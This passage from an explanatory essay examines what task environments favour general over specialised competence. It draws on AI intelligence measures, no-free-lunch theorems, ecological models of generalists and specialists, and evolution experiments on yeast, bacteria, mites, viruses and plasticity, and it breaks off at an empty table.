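# What task environments select for general rather than narrow competence in learning systems

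## What is general competence, and what selects for it?

General competence is the ability to do acceptably well at many different tasks, including ones the system has never encountered. People have a lot of it, rats have a fair amount, and a large language model can write a sonnet, debug a script and explain a tax form. Other systems play a single board game better than any human but can do nothing else. Biologists, computer scientists and economists have all asked where this difference comes from, mostly for their own kind of system. It comes partly from the system's internal structure, such as a brain or a network architecture, and partly from the tasks it faced while evolution, training or competition was shaping it.

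A *task environment* is the set of situations, goals and feedback in which a learner trains or competes, together with how often each one occurs. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) represents it as a set of tasks with a probability measure over them. Two environments with the same tasks but different probabilities can reward very different learners. *Selection* is any process that keeps what scores well in a task environment and discards the rest. A *generalist* does acceptably well across many tasks or conditions, while a *specialist* does well on a few and poorly elsewhere. In diet, for example, raccoons are generalists that eat almost anything, and koalas are specialists that eat eucalyptus leaves.

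### Knowing the answers and learning them

A system can handle many tasks because the answers were built in, or because it can work them out when a task comes up. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives an example of built-in answers, a chatbot whose engineer typed in all of its replies. The chatbot may cover thousands of questions, but the engineer worked out every answer, and nobody expects it to handle a question the engineer left out. A child who has never seen a chessboard and plays a passable game a few weeks later shows the ability to learn.

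Being able to do tasks already and being able to learn new ones are also distinct in ordinary life. A young child learns new things fast but makes mistakes that any adult would avoid, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether the child is as intelligent as the adult. They treat this as a question of time scale, namely whether the agent must handle the task at once, after a little practice, or only eventually. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, similarly sort definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by whether the machine must do tasks out of the box or learn to do them. Most animals and most language models do some of both, which is one reason generality is hard to measure.

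### Three measures of generality

Legg and Hutter average reward over environments. Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple worlds count for most.

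Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores poorly on this measure because it gets a lot of reward in one fairly complicated environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of the reward each action has produced so far and picks the best-looking action 90% of the time, and a random one otherwise.

K is not computable, so one can only approximate Υ. The weights are also open to dispute, because they turn Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, into a probability distribution over worlds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that step but supports judging performance across many environments. Someone who shares the objection can use other weights in the same formula, but the resulting measure could no longer be called "universal".

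Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skill. The worry is that anyone can buy a high score on a known task, either by building in the solution or by supplying unlimited training data. So the formula divides by both:

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ P(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value of reaching it. The inner sum runs over the training histories C that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability P(C). P on its own is how much of the solution the system had before training, and E is how much relevant new information training supplied. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that neither the starting system nor the best behaviour during training contains. A program with the solution built in has a GD near zero and scores almost nothing, however well it performs.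 This formula also depends on shortest-program lengths that nobody can compute exactly, and somebody has to choose the tasks and their values.

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, has studied a different property, how evenly a system succeeds across tasks. *I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares two agents that both average 0.8 on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on each, while the other is perfect on four and scores zero on the fifth. The first looks more general because its scores vary less. But low variance indicates generality only if the tasks are equally hard, since any sensible agent does better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

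Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore plot success against difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. Capability Ψ is the area under that curve. Spread is

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

and generality is 1/S. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has zero spread and unlimited generality, even if the difficulty at which it stops is low. On this account a system can be fully general and not very capable.

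An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. System A solves two easy tasks and fails two hard ones. System B solves both hard tasks and one of the easy ones.

| | Easy task 1 | Easy task 2 | Hard task 1 | Hard task 2 | Average reward | Acquisition efficiency | Generality (1/S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | unlimited |
| System B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.89 |

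In this example, we assume that each environment takes two bits to describe, so each has a weight of one quarter in the average. For generality, we assume that the easy tasks fill the difficulty range from 0 to 1 and the hard tasks fill the range from 1 to 2. For efficiency, we assume that ω and θ are 1 and GD is 0.5 throughout, and that priors plus experience total 1 for A and 5 for B on each task solved. B then does better on average reward, and A does better on generality and efficiency. If the totals for priors and experience are swapped between A and B, B also does better on efficiency, and the other columns don't change.

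Real systems show the same split. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability on letter-series puzzles but were less general than most of the 48 human participants, because they solved some difficult series and missed simple ones of another kind. Among 496 people solving mazes, capability and a normalised version of generality had a correlation of only 0.03. Dhar and colleagues conclude that a mean score in AI testing does not distinguish a system that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest.

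The claim that an environment selects for generality is ambiguous unless we specify how generality is measured. Selection processes mostly favor something like high average reward, weighted by how often each task comes up. A system that does well on this measure may or may not learn efficiently or perform evenly across tasks.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Each measure needs a set of tasks or a weighting over them. No definition can avoid this, because of a theorem about search that Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

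Take a finite set X of candidate solutions and a finite set Y of possible costs. A problem is any function f from X to Y. A search algorithm looks at the candidates it has tried and the costs it has seen, then picks a candidate it has not yet tried. For any two such algorithms a and b, any number of trials m, and any sequence d of m costs,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where both sums run over every function f from X to Y, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a sees exactly the costs d in its first m trials on f. It follows that any performance score computed from those costs has the same average for both algorithms, if every possible problem gets equal weight. Random search does as well as anything else. So does an algorithm that climbs towards high costs when the aim is to find low ones.

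Suppose an algorithm has tried ten candidates. Among all the functions that agree with those ten results, each possible value occurs equally often for an untried eleventh candidate. The past results therefore carry no information about the next one, so no algorithm can use them to choose a better candidate.

Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version of the no-free-lunch result. When problems are equally likely, the result holds for a set of functions if and only if shuffling the candidates of any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set. Almost no sets meet this condition once X and Y reach a reasonable size. A modest regularity, such as a limit on how sharply costs can jump between neighbouring candidates, is enough to violate it.

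Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the uniform weighting of problems was a tool for proofs, not a claim about the world. He adds that knowing that real problems are not all equally likely does not tell you which algorithm to use. An algorithm's performance is the inner product of two lists of numbers, one describing the algorithm and the other giving the probability of each problem, so an algorithm does well when the two lists are closely aligned.

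*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) is more optimistic, arguing that real-world problems share a great deal of structure that neural networks' built-in preferences happen to fit, so the theorem may not restrict machine learning in practice. Wolpert replies to arguments of this type that they assume a particular distribution of problems and then show that some algorithms suit it. Both can be right, because the theorem leaves the distribution open, and whether actual tasks are mostly simple and related is an empirical question.

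Generality is always relative to some distribution of tasks. For example, Chollet cites experiments in which people quickly find, by eye, nearly the shortest route through a small set of points. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. The two problems are mathematically similar, but our ancestors had little need to find the longest route.

People nonetheless use the theorem to argue that general intelligence is impossible. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, apply it to definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. LeCun had already called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder (2025) reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete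 BS"*. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the distribution it learns. He claimed only that a brain's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so people handle a small fraction of the possible problems.

The two sides now agree on the mathematics and disagree about a word. The theorem rules out superior performance across all possible functions, but it leaves open whether one system can do well across the tasks that a physical world or an economy contains. Goldfeder and colleagues also recast the theorem as a budget, in which finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each one. That is a separate argument, and it assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. If effort spent on one task also helps with others,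 the same energy covers more tasks.

### Three selectors

Natural selection acts on genomes, which vary through mutation and recombination, and the only feedback is how many surviving descendants they leave. Gradient training adjusts a network's weights, and each step nudges them in whichever direction locally improves a number that engineers choose, the loss or reward on the training tasks. Market competition acts on firms, products and designs, and success depends on whether buyers will pay more for a product than it costs to supply. A commercial AI model goes through gradient training, which shapes its weights, and then market competition, in which customers decide whether anyone keeps running it.

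Goldfeder and colleagues compare markets to nature. Firms that fall below the required performance disappear, much as badly adapted organisms do, and AI models that are too costly or unreliable will lose out to systems better matched to their domains. They conclude that specialisation wins. The comparison seems fair, but the conclusion needs an extra premise about what the environment rewards. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a case where selection favours breadth, even though no one has made breadth a goal. Suppose three situations are equally common and equally rewarding, but two are easy and one is hard. If brainpower is limited, a species that manages the two easy ones will tend to outdo a species that manages only the hard one. Which case is typical depends on the drawbacks and benefits of breadth, which biologists' trade-off models make explicit.

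### Favoured and reachable

Chess was the main test case for the idea that a hard enough task will produce general intelligence. Drawing on studies of human players, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involved reasoning, search, planning, means-ends analysis and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a machine champion would need all of these. Deep Blue later beat Garry Kasparov using tree search and a great deal of hardware. According to Chollet, its builders had learned how to make a chess program, but neither the program nor that knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games.

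Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that would also be useful for other things. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of general competence in a human, but researchers mistakenly concluded that the game itself requires general competence.

The claim that chess selects for general intelligence conflates whether a general solution is *favoured*, meaning that a general learner would score best in the environment, with whether it is *reachable*, meaning that the selection process can find it by small steps. In chess with fixed rules, a narrow program scores best, so a general solution is not favoured and there is no reason to expect selection to produce one.

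Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess were altered, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers modified it. An environment where the rules change before every game therefore favours a learner, but selection would not necessarily produce one. Suppose selection starts from programs with fixed strategies, in a league where one set of rules is more common than the others. A partly developed learner wastes moves on exploration and gains little from them, so it may well lose to a fixed program tuned to the common rules. Selection would then keep the fixed program, and a fully developed learner would never evolve.

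Narrow competence can also improve in small, steady steps. Chollet imagines a system that stores every situation it has seen along with a good response. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited data, such a system can master any video game. Each added entry raises its score a little, but the system doesn't learn the next game any faster, however many entries it stores.

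When an environment produces only specialists, a general solution may have had no advantage there, or it may have had one but the learning process could not reach it. Fixing the first problem requires changing the tasks, while fixing the second requires changing the starting point, the order of the tasks or the size of the steps. The same ambiguity affects AI forecasts, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo's easy-paths and hard-paths hypotheses are rival guesses about how readily training environments lead to general intelligence.

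## When does natural selection favour a generalist over specialists?

Almost every habitat varies from place to place and from season to season. A species that did well in all conditions would have more food and more room, yet few species tolerate a wide range of environments. In the 1960s the ecologist Richard Levins asked why every species isn't a flexible generalist. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, trace the usual answer to him: adapting to several conditions must involve some trade-off. The *cost of generality* is the performance a generalist gives up on a task compared with a specialist in that task. Whether selection favours the generalist depends on how large this cost is and on how the conditions vary.

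### Trade-off shape and grain

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, describes each possible type of organism by its fitness in two conditions, W₁ and W₂. Plotted on a graph, the types form a cloud of points whose outer edge shows the best available combinations. If the two conditions are similar compared with what one individual can tolerate, the edge bulges outward (a convex set), and a type halfway between two specialists is almost as fit in each condition as the specialist for that condition. If the conditions are very different, the edge sags inward (a concave set), and the halfway type does badly in both.

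The other factor is how organisms meet the conditions. An environment has a fine *grain* if one individual meets many conditions in its life, and a coarse grain if it meets only one. A bird that feeds in woods and fields every day lives in a fine-grained environment, while a caterpillar that spends its life on one plant lives in a coarse-grained one. With a fine grain, good and bad experiences average out within each life, so a type grows at the rate

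p · W₁ + (1 − p) · W₂

where p is the share of condition 1. If the whole population instead meets condition 1 in some generations and condition 2 in others, the results multiply, and average growth per generation is the geometric mean

W₁^p · W₂^(1−p)

A type with zero fitness in one condition then dies out the first time that condition occurs, however well it does in the other.

Suppose a specialist has fitness 1.0 at home and 0.2 away, a generalist has 0.5 in both conditions, and the conditions are equally common.

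| How organisms meet the conditions | Specialist | Generalist | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lifetime averages both | 0.60 | 0.50 | Specialist |
| Conditions alternate by generation | 0.45 | 0.50 | Generalist |
| Individuals stay in one habitat, and each habitat has its own specialist | 1.00 | 0.50 | Specialists |

The organisms and the frequencies are the same in every row, but the winner changes. To win, the generalist needs a fitness above 0.6 when lifetimes average the conditions, above 0.45 when generations alternate, and above 1.0 when each habitat has its own specialist. Visher and Boots give a simpler rule for parasites with two hosts, which is that specialists evolve if the generalist is less than half as fit on each host as that host's specialist. That rule fits specialists that can't use the other host at all. The specialist in the example has a fitness of 0.2 in the other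 condition, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6.

The generalist's advantage also depends on how often each condition occurs. When conditions vary between generations, the generalist in the example loses its advantage once one condition makes up more than about 57% of generations, because the specialist in that condition then has few enough bad generations to outcompete it.

Variation over time also allows a mixed strategy, in which the species copes with both conditions although no individual does. Levins found this to be the best strategy on a concave set. If half of every generation specialised in condition 1 and half in condition 2, average fitness would be 0.6 in either condition, compared with the generalist's 0.5. The strategy works only if the same parents produce both kinds of offspring, because the mix has to be restored each generation. Two separate lineages of specialists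 would each still grow at 0.45.

In another model, Levins fixed the total fitness C that a population could spread over all conditions and asked how best to divide it. If each individual's fitness averages over the conditions in its lifetime, all of C should go to the most common condition. If conditions vary between generations, each should get a share equal to its frequency, so a less predictable environment favours a broader population. For example, suppose C is 1 and condition 1 occurs in 70% of generations. The best split is 0.7 and 0.3, which gives a long-run growth factor of about 0.54 per generation. An even split gives 0.50, and a population that puts everything on condition 1 goes extinct. The logarithm of the best growth factor is log C minus the uncertainty of the environment, −Σ P log P, where P is the frequency of each condition.

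Levins concluded that uncertain conditions broaden a species' range, while diverse but reliable conditions lead to specialisation. He trusted this conclusion because models with different simplifications led to it. The models identify the population that would grow fastest, but Levins did not claim that evolution would reach it. Kisdi (2001) argues that the shape of the trade-off also determines whether evolution has a stable end point, meaning a strategy that no mutant can displace. None of this work includes learning, which lets one individual adjust to each condition as it comes.

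Variation in space tends to protect specialists, because each can live in the habitat that suits it, whereas variation over time exposes every lineage to every condition. Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022), in *Effective specialist or jack of all trades?*, note that enough movement between habitats can make spatial variation favour generalists instead. Similarly, in the models that Visher and Boots review, selection favours generalist parasites more strongly when infections pass more often between host types than within one, even if generalism lowers their fitness in other ways.

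### Costs that need no trade-off

Biologists usually explain trade-offs by *antagonistic pleiotropy*, in which a mutation that helps in one condition is harmful in another. A generalist can fall behind specialists even without such mutations.

Selection acts weakly on traits that an organism rarely uses. Suppose a parasite species infects two hosts, and each individual lives on only one. A mutation that is useful on host A helps only the individuals that land there. *The Evolutionary and Molecular Features of Broad Host-Range Necrotrophy in Plant Pathogenic Fungi* gives the rate at which such mutations spread through the whole species as 2ps, where p is the probability of meeting the host on which the mutation helps and s is the strength of selection. If the advantage is 2%, this rate is 0.04 for a specialist and 0.02 for a generalist that meets the host half the time. The generalist therefore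 adapts more slowly to each host than a specialist does.

Harmful mutations also last longer in a generalist. A mutation that reduces performance only on host B doesn't affect individuals on host A, so selection removes it slowly. Biologists call the resulting decay *mutation accumulation*, and Visher and Boots credit Tadeusz Kawecki and Michael Whitlock with applying it to generalists. On this account, a generalist could start out equal to every specialist and still become worse than them, because selection can't maintain all of its abilities at once.

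A larger population offsets some of the generalist's disadvantage. If its numbers grow in proportion to its range of hosts, more useful mutations arise, and as many eventually spread as in a specialist. But each takes longer to spread through the larger population. Useful mutations in different individuals also compete with one another, and harmful ones spread when they share a genome with useful ones. If the hosts keep evolving new defences, the generalist may never catch up.

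Specialists can persist even when generalists have no disadvantage. According to Visher and Boots, the biologist James Fry showed that it is enough for organisms to be able to choose where they live and for some mutations to help a lot in one habitat but little or not at all elsewhere. An insect with such a mutation gains by staying on the plant where the mutation helps, even though it does no harm on other plants.

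Whether a generalist can catch up with specialists depends on why it is behind. More time or a larger population may be enough if it adapts slowly, but more time will not help if the cause is a trade-off.

### How often do trade-offs appear?

An experiment with a mosquito parasite appears to show a classic trade-off between specialising and generalising. Legros and Koella (2010), in *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, kept the parasite for 13 generations on one of four genetically uniform lines of mosquito, on a mixture of all four, or on each in turn. Parasites kept on one line infected 73.7% of larvae from that line but only 53.5% of larvae from the others. The generalists, from the mixed and alternating treatments, infected about 63.5%. The specialists averaged 58.5% over all four lines, slightly less than the generalists, but the difference was not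 statistically significant. The alternating parasites had spent only three or four generations on each line, and Legros and Koella accept that those parasites may have had too little time to adapt.

Many other experiments find that generalists have no disadvantage. Dutilleul, Réale and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments*, raised nematode worms for 22 generations in uranium, in salt, or alternating between the two. At generation 18, the worms from the alternating treatment did at least as well as the specialists in both pollutants. All the pollution-adapted worms did worse than unexposed ones in clean conditions, so adaptation had a drawback, but it was no greater for two pollutants than for one.

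Results from viruses are similar. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (2024) reviews work on a virus that infects bacteria, in which generalists that evolved on mixed hosts rarely showed a fitness trade-off. Across viruses, Visher and Boots report that fitness on one host can be negatively correlated, uncorrelated or positively correlated with fitness on another.

Defenders of trade-offs reply that trade-offs appear only near the limit of performance. Biologists call that limit the *Pareto front*, the set of combinations where getting better at one task requires getting worse at another. It corresponds to the outer edge of Levins's graph. A population well inside the edge can improve at everything at once, so early in an experiment a generalist may seem to sacrifice nothing. Visher and Boots cite bacteria that at first adapted to several foods as fast as specialists did, then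 fell behind. They also describe a meta-analysis by Lisa Bono and colleagues, in which trade-offs were more common in longer experiments, in constant environments, and where conditions varied in space rather than over time.

In an experiment by Skoracka and colleagues, generalists fell behind specialists over time. The generalists were wheat curl mites, a crop pest, moved between wheat and barley every three generations. After 45 generations they grew as fast on barley as mites that had lived only on barley, but by generation 60 they grew significantly more slowly. On wheat they were already behind the wheat specialists at generation 45, which makes sense if mites collected from wheat were near their limit on it from the start. The barley result could also reflect slower adaptation, since the barley specialists had twice as much exposure to barley and kept improving.

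The mites that switched hosts also did better than both kinds of specialist on rye and smooth brome, two plants that none of them had encountered during the experiment. Most studies of what organisms lose by being generalists test them only in the conditions they evolved in, so they can miss this benefit. Skoracka and colleagues could not tell whether the mites had evolved a general way of handling plant defences or a collection of specific ones that happened to work.

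The performance-limit explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a generalist with no apparent trade-off has not reached the limit yet. It also implies that if conditions change often enough to keep populations away from the limit, trade-offs will have little influence on whether selection favours generalists or specialists.

### The yeast experiment

Rare outcomes are easy to miss in an experiment with only a few populations. In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes*, Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore evolved 448 lineages of brewer's yeast, two to a population, and told them apart by short DNA barcodes. They tested seven patterns of stress, each with salt and with copper, making 14 treatments. Three patterns held the dose constant, at 0%, 40% or 80% of the amount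 that would kill the ancestral yeast. The other four switched daily between two doses: 0% and 40%, 20% and 60%, 40% and 80%, or 0% and 80%. The experiment lasted 50 days, or about 500 generations, so populations in the switching treatments spent about ten generations at each dose before the next switch.

Afterwards the researchers mixed the evolved yeast with a reference strain, let them compete for two days, and counted barcodes to see which lineages had gained. They plotted each lineage's improvement without stress against its improvement at the 80% dose. A straight line between the average specialist from 0% and the average specialist from 80% showed how a generalist would perform if it had no disadvantage from being a generalist. They then compared the lineages from the switching treatments with this line.

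| | Below the line (a cost) | No clear difference | Above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt, 105 lineages | 58 (55%) | 30 (29%) | 17 (16%) |
| Copper, 88 lineages | 46 (52%) | 34 (39%) | 8 (9%) |

Compromise was the usual result, but it doesn't require a trade-off. Yeast that evolved at a constant high dose of copper lost no fitness in copper-free medium, yet about half of the lineages that evolved under switching conditions still had a fitness disadvantage. Fasanello and colleagues think slower adaptation is the likely reason.

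The 25 lineages above the line are the more surprising result. Fasanello and colleagues report that such generalists can beat specialists even in the specialists' own environments. Because the line joins averages, a lineage above it has not necessarily beaten the best specialist. But when a generalist does win in a constant environment, selection there favours it over the typical specialist that evolved there, and populations in that environment could not easily evolve into the generalist.

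Fasanello and colleagues suggest that switching between environments may let populations reach combinations of mutations they would otherwise miss. Suppose the best combination requires a first mutation that is slightly harmful without salt. In a constant salt-free environment, selection removes that mutation before the others can arise. If salt returns every other day and the mutation helps in salt, it can survive long enough for the others to arise. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it showed that varying the environment can help selection produce adaptations that are better even in one fixed condition.

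### Bacteria on a single sugar

A constant environment should be the best place to see a specialist evolve. In a long-term experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988, 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* grow on glucose and are moved to fresh medium every day. After 20,000 generations, the bacteria were about 70% fitter on glucose. Vaughn Cooper and Lenski measured their respiration, a sign of metabolic activity, on 95 carbon sources and found that separate populations had lost the ability to use many of the same ones.

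*The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) explains why the losses were attributed to trade-offs rather than to the accumulation of random mutations. The losses came early, when the populations were adapting to glucose fastest. Many populations also lost the same abilities, which would be unlikely if the decay were random. Some populations had become *mutators*, whose faulty DNA repair can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold. If mutation accumulation were the cause, the mutators should have lost far more abilities than the other populations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

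Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration test and found that respiration had fallen even on glucose, although the bacteria had clearly become better at growing on it. They therefore measured growth rates directly, mostly on foods where the earlier test had shown losses. Counting each case where a strain grew faster than its ancestor as a gain and each case where it grew slower as a loss, they found 165 gains and 99 losses at 20,000 generations, but 119 gains and 167 losses at 50,000.

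The mutators accounted for most of the later decline. At 50,000 generations the strains with normal mutation rates still had more gains than losses, 80 to 52, while the mutators had 39 gains and 115 losses. Leiby and Marx also grew the bacteria at 30°C instead of 37°C, reasoning that cooler conditions would help if random mutations had made proteins unstable. Mutators regained growth in 35 of the 61 cases where they had lost it completely, compared with 6 of 23 for the other strains.

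Some trade-offs probably remain. For example, every population lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on. Leiby and Marx point out that only tests of individual mutations could establish the cause of each loss. Cooper, reassessing the earlier conclusion, accepts that there were fewer trade-offs than it implied and that mutation accumulation made the mutators specialists.

The losses also followed no obvious pattern. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* (2016) sets out the general principle that similar tasks should interfere with each other less. Leiby and Marx expected cells to do better on foods they process much like glucose than on other foods, but similarity to glucose predicted neither gains nor losses.

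After 20,000 generations on a single sugar, the bacteria had improved on more of the tested foods than they had declined on. They became more specialised later, mostly through disuse of their other abilities. An environment can therefore produce specialists without ever favouring them over generalists, so the fact that specialists evolved somewhere is weak evidence that specialising was an advantage.

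### Competitors and empty niches

A generalist's success also depends on which specialists are present. In the worked example, the generalist loses in both habitats when each has its own specialist. If one habitat has no specialist of its own, the generalist can hold it, because its fitness there is 0.5 and the visiting specialist's is only 0.2. It still loses the other habitat. Visher and Boots report experiments in which a host without a specialist, an *empty niche*, selected for generalists. They expect the advantage to be temporary, because a specialist will probably evolve to fill the niche.

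The virus lambda infects bacteria by attaching to a protein on their surface, and one laboratory strain can use either of two proteins, LamB and OmpF. When biologists grow this generalist on a mixture of cells, some with only LamB and some with only OmpF, it repeatedly splits into two specialists. Doud, Gupta and colleagues built viruses with all 512 combinations of nine mutations that arise during the split (*Competition-driven eco-evolutionary feedback reshapes bacteriophage lambda's fitness landscape and enables speciation*, 2024). They measured the fitness of each alongside the original generalist, the LamB specialist or the OmpF specialist.

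The value of a mutation depended on the competitor, even when the supply of cells was the same. Doud and colleagues explain that once OmpF specialists are common, they use up the cells with OmpF, so a virus gains more by being good at infecting cells through LamB. They then used their measurements to simulate evolution. The viruses diversified only when the simulation let fitness values shift as competitors evolved, so a model that scores each type in isolation would not have predicted the split.

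A species can broaden its range of foods or habitats after a competitor or predator disappears, which ecologists call *ecological release*. In *Experimental demonstration of ecological character displacement*, Tyerman, Bertrand and colleagues (2008) studied *E. coli* that had split into types specialising in different foods, and found that the types became more alike when competition between them was relaxed. However, *Experimental evolution of competing bean beetle species reveals long‐term reversals of short‐term evolution* (2020) found no consistent divergence between competing beetles and describes the evidence for such divergence in general as relatively scarce.

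Generalists and specialists can also coexist. In some models that Visher and Boots describe, hosts split into a resistant type that breeds slowly and a vulnerable type that breeds fast. The parasites then split into generalists that can infect the resistant hosts and specialists that live on the vulnerable ones. Host abundance also matters. In the Φ6 experiments, generalists could outcompete specialists if the new host made up a large enough share of the available cells.

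Over longer periods, extinction also affects which strategies remain. Competition with specialists probably raises the extinction rate of generalists, according to the review of plant-attacking fungi. But Visher and Boots cite evidence from living and fossil groups that specialist lineages die out more often than generalist ones. Even a specialist that outcompetes its rivals in every generation may die out if it loses the habitat it depends on.

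## When does a changing environment select for learning?

In Levins's models, a generalist has one form that must serve in every condition. An organism can instead change its behaviour or form during its lifetime in response to cues, which biologists call *plasticity*. Learning is one kind of plasticity. Some kinds of environmental change favour organisms that ignore their experience, although biologists often argue that learning evolves where the environment changes.

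### Four responses to change

Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, simulated animals whose insulation, such as fur, has to match the temperature. The temperature at time t is

E(t) = A · sin(2πt / (L · R)) + B · ε

where L is the lifespan (five time steps) and R is the number of generations in one full cycle of warm and cold. The second term adds random noise ε, and A and B set the weights of the cycle and the noise. Before the temperature changes, each animal receives a cue. The predictability P is 1 if the cue is a perfect guide to the coming temperature and 0 if it is no guide at all.

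Genes determine whether an animal uses the cue. If it doesn't, its insulation stays at an inherited value. If it does, its insulation is I₀ + b · C, where C is the cue and I₀ and b are inherited numbers. Another gene controls whether a plastic animal adjusts only while it develops or throughout its life. The lifetime payoff of a plastic animal is

W = exp(−τ · M) − k_d − n · k_a

Here M is the total mismatch between insulation and temperature over the animal's life, and τ (0.25) sets how strongly mismatch lowers the payoff. Plasticity lowers the payoff by k_d (0.02) during development and by k_a (0.01) for each of n later adjustments. An animal that adjusts four times therefore loses 0.06, where the highest possible payoff is 1. Animals that ignore the cue have neither deduction.

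Botero and colleagues first compared purely random environmental variation with a regular cycle. In both, plasticity evolved when the cue was perfectly reliable but not when it was useless, so whether animals could anticipate the variation mattered much more than whether it was random or regular. They then kept only the cycle and varied P and R, running 100 simulations for each combination, each with 5,000 animals over 50,000 generations. Results were mostly consistent across runs, and each of four outcomes occupied its own region of P and R values.

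| Outcome | Where it evolved | Possible example in nature |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible plasticity: animals keep adjusting all their lives | Fast, predictable change | Hibernation |
| Plasticity in development only | Slower, predictable change | Water fleas that grow a lifelong helmet if predatory fish are around |
| Bet-hedging: animals ignore the cue and have either an average form or one of two forms at random | Fast, unpredictable change | Bacteria that vary in whether they grow surface fibres |
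| Tracking by mutation: animals ignore the cue, and the average form shifts over many generations | Slow, unpredictable change | Gradual shifts in birds' breeding dates |

When the cycle is slow, the temperature hardly changes within one life, so an animal that adjusts after development loses more fitness by adjusting than it gains. Unreliable cues reduce the gain further, because some adjustments are mistakes. If the cue is poor and the cycle is slow, the population can track the temperature through mutation, with a slight lag. If the cycle is fast, neither mutation nor plasticity works, and the best remaining option is to hedge by producing a random mix of forms, which is the mixed strategy from Levins's models. Doubling either fitness penalty for plasticity raised the cue reliability needed for plasticity to evolve.

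### Why populations collapse at a boundary

Botero and colleagues also let population size vary. An animal with a perfect match and no costs would leave 2.2 offspring on average. They took populations that had already evolved in one environment and changed P or R. Populations usually survived even large changes within a region, but small changes across a boundary often wiped them out. In one example, R was 1 and predictability fell from 0.3 to 0.2, which moved the population from the region for reversible plasticity to the one for bet-hedging. Population sizes fell immediately, and most populations went extinct.

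One reason is that fast, unpredictable environments are hard for any population. The other is that a bet-hedger needs different settings from a plastic animal for nearly every gene in the model. Once the cue becomes too unreliable, plastic animals leave fewer than one offspring each on average, and the shrinking population produces fewer of the necessary mutations. Populations were also more likely to go extinct when they moved the other way, into a more predictable environment, because the first mutations towards plasticity often produce a badly adapted animal unless others accompany them. Populations were much more likely to succeed in moving between the two kinds of plasticity, which takes only simple genetic changes.

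The four regions show which strategy selection favours, but a population may be unable to evolve it. The original simulations started with randomly assigned genes, so plastic and non-plastic animals were both present from the first generation. A population that has spent thousands of generations adapting to one environment has much less genetic variation.

### Reliability and fixity

In this model, a given cue indicates the same temperature in every generation, so the right response to it can be inherited. An individual that learns can also change which cues it responds to, or how it responds to them. This is useful if the best response differs between generations.

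*On the Evolution of Learning* describes two extremes in which learning will not evolve if it has any drawbacks. In a completely fixed environment, inherited behaviour does just as well with fewer drawbacks. In a completely unpredictable one, the past carries no information about the future. In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens proposed handling the cases in between by separating two kinds of change. Selection favours learning when experience predicts the best action well (high *reliability*) and the best action varies between generations (low *fixity*).

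Suppose an animal can eat one of two foods, and food A is the better one in a share f of generations. An animal with an inherited preference for A is then right with frequency f. A learner tries both foods when young and sticks with whichever seemed better, which is the right choice with frequency r. If learning costs c, the learner does better when

r − c > f

The table shows the results for a cost of 0.05 and two reliabilities, 0.9 and 0.6.

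| How often A is better (f) | Inherited preference | Learner, r = 0.9 | Learner, r = 0.6 | Does learning pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
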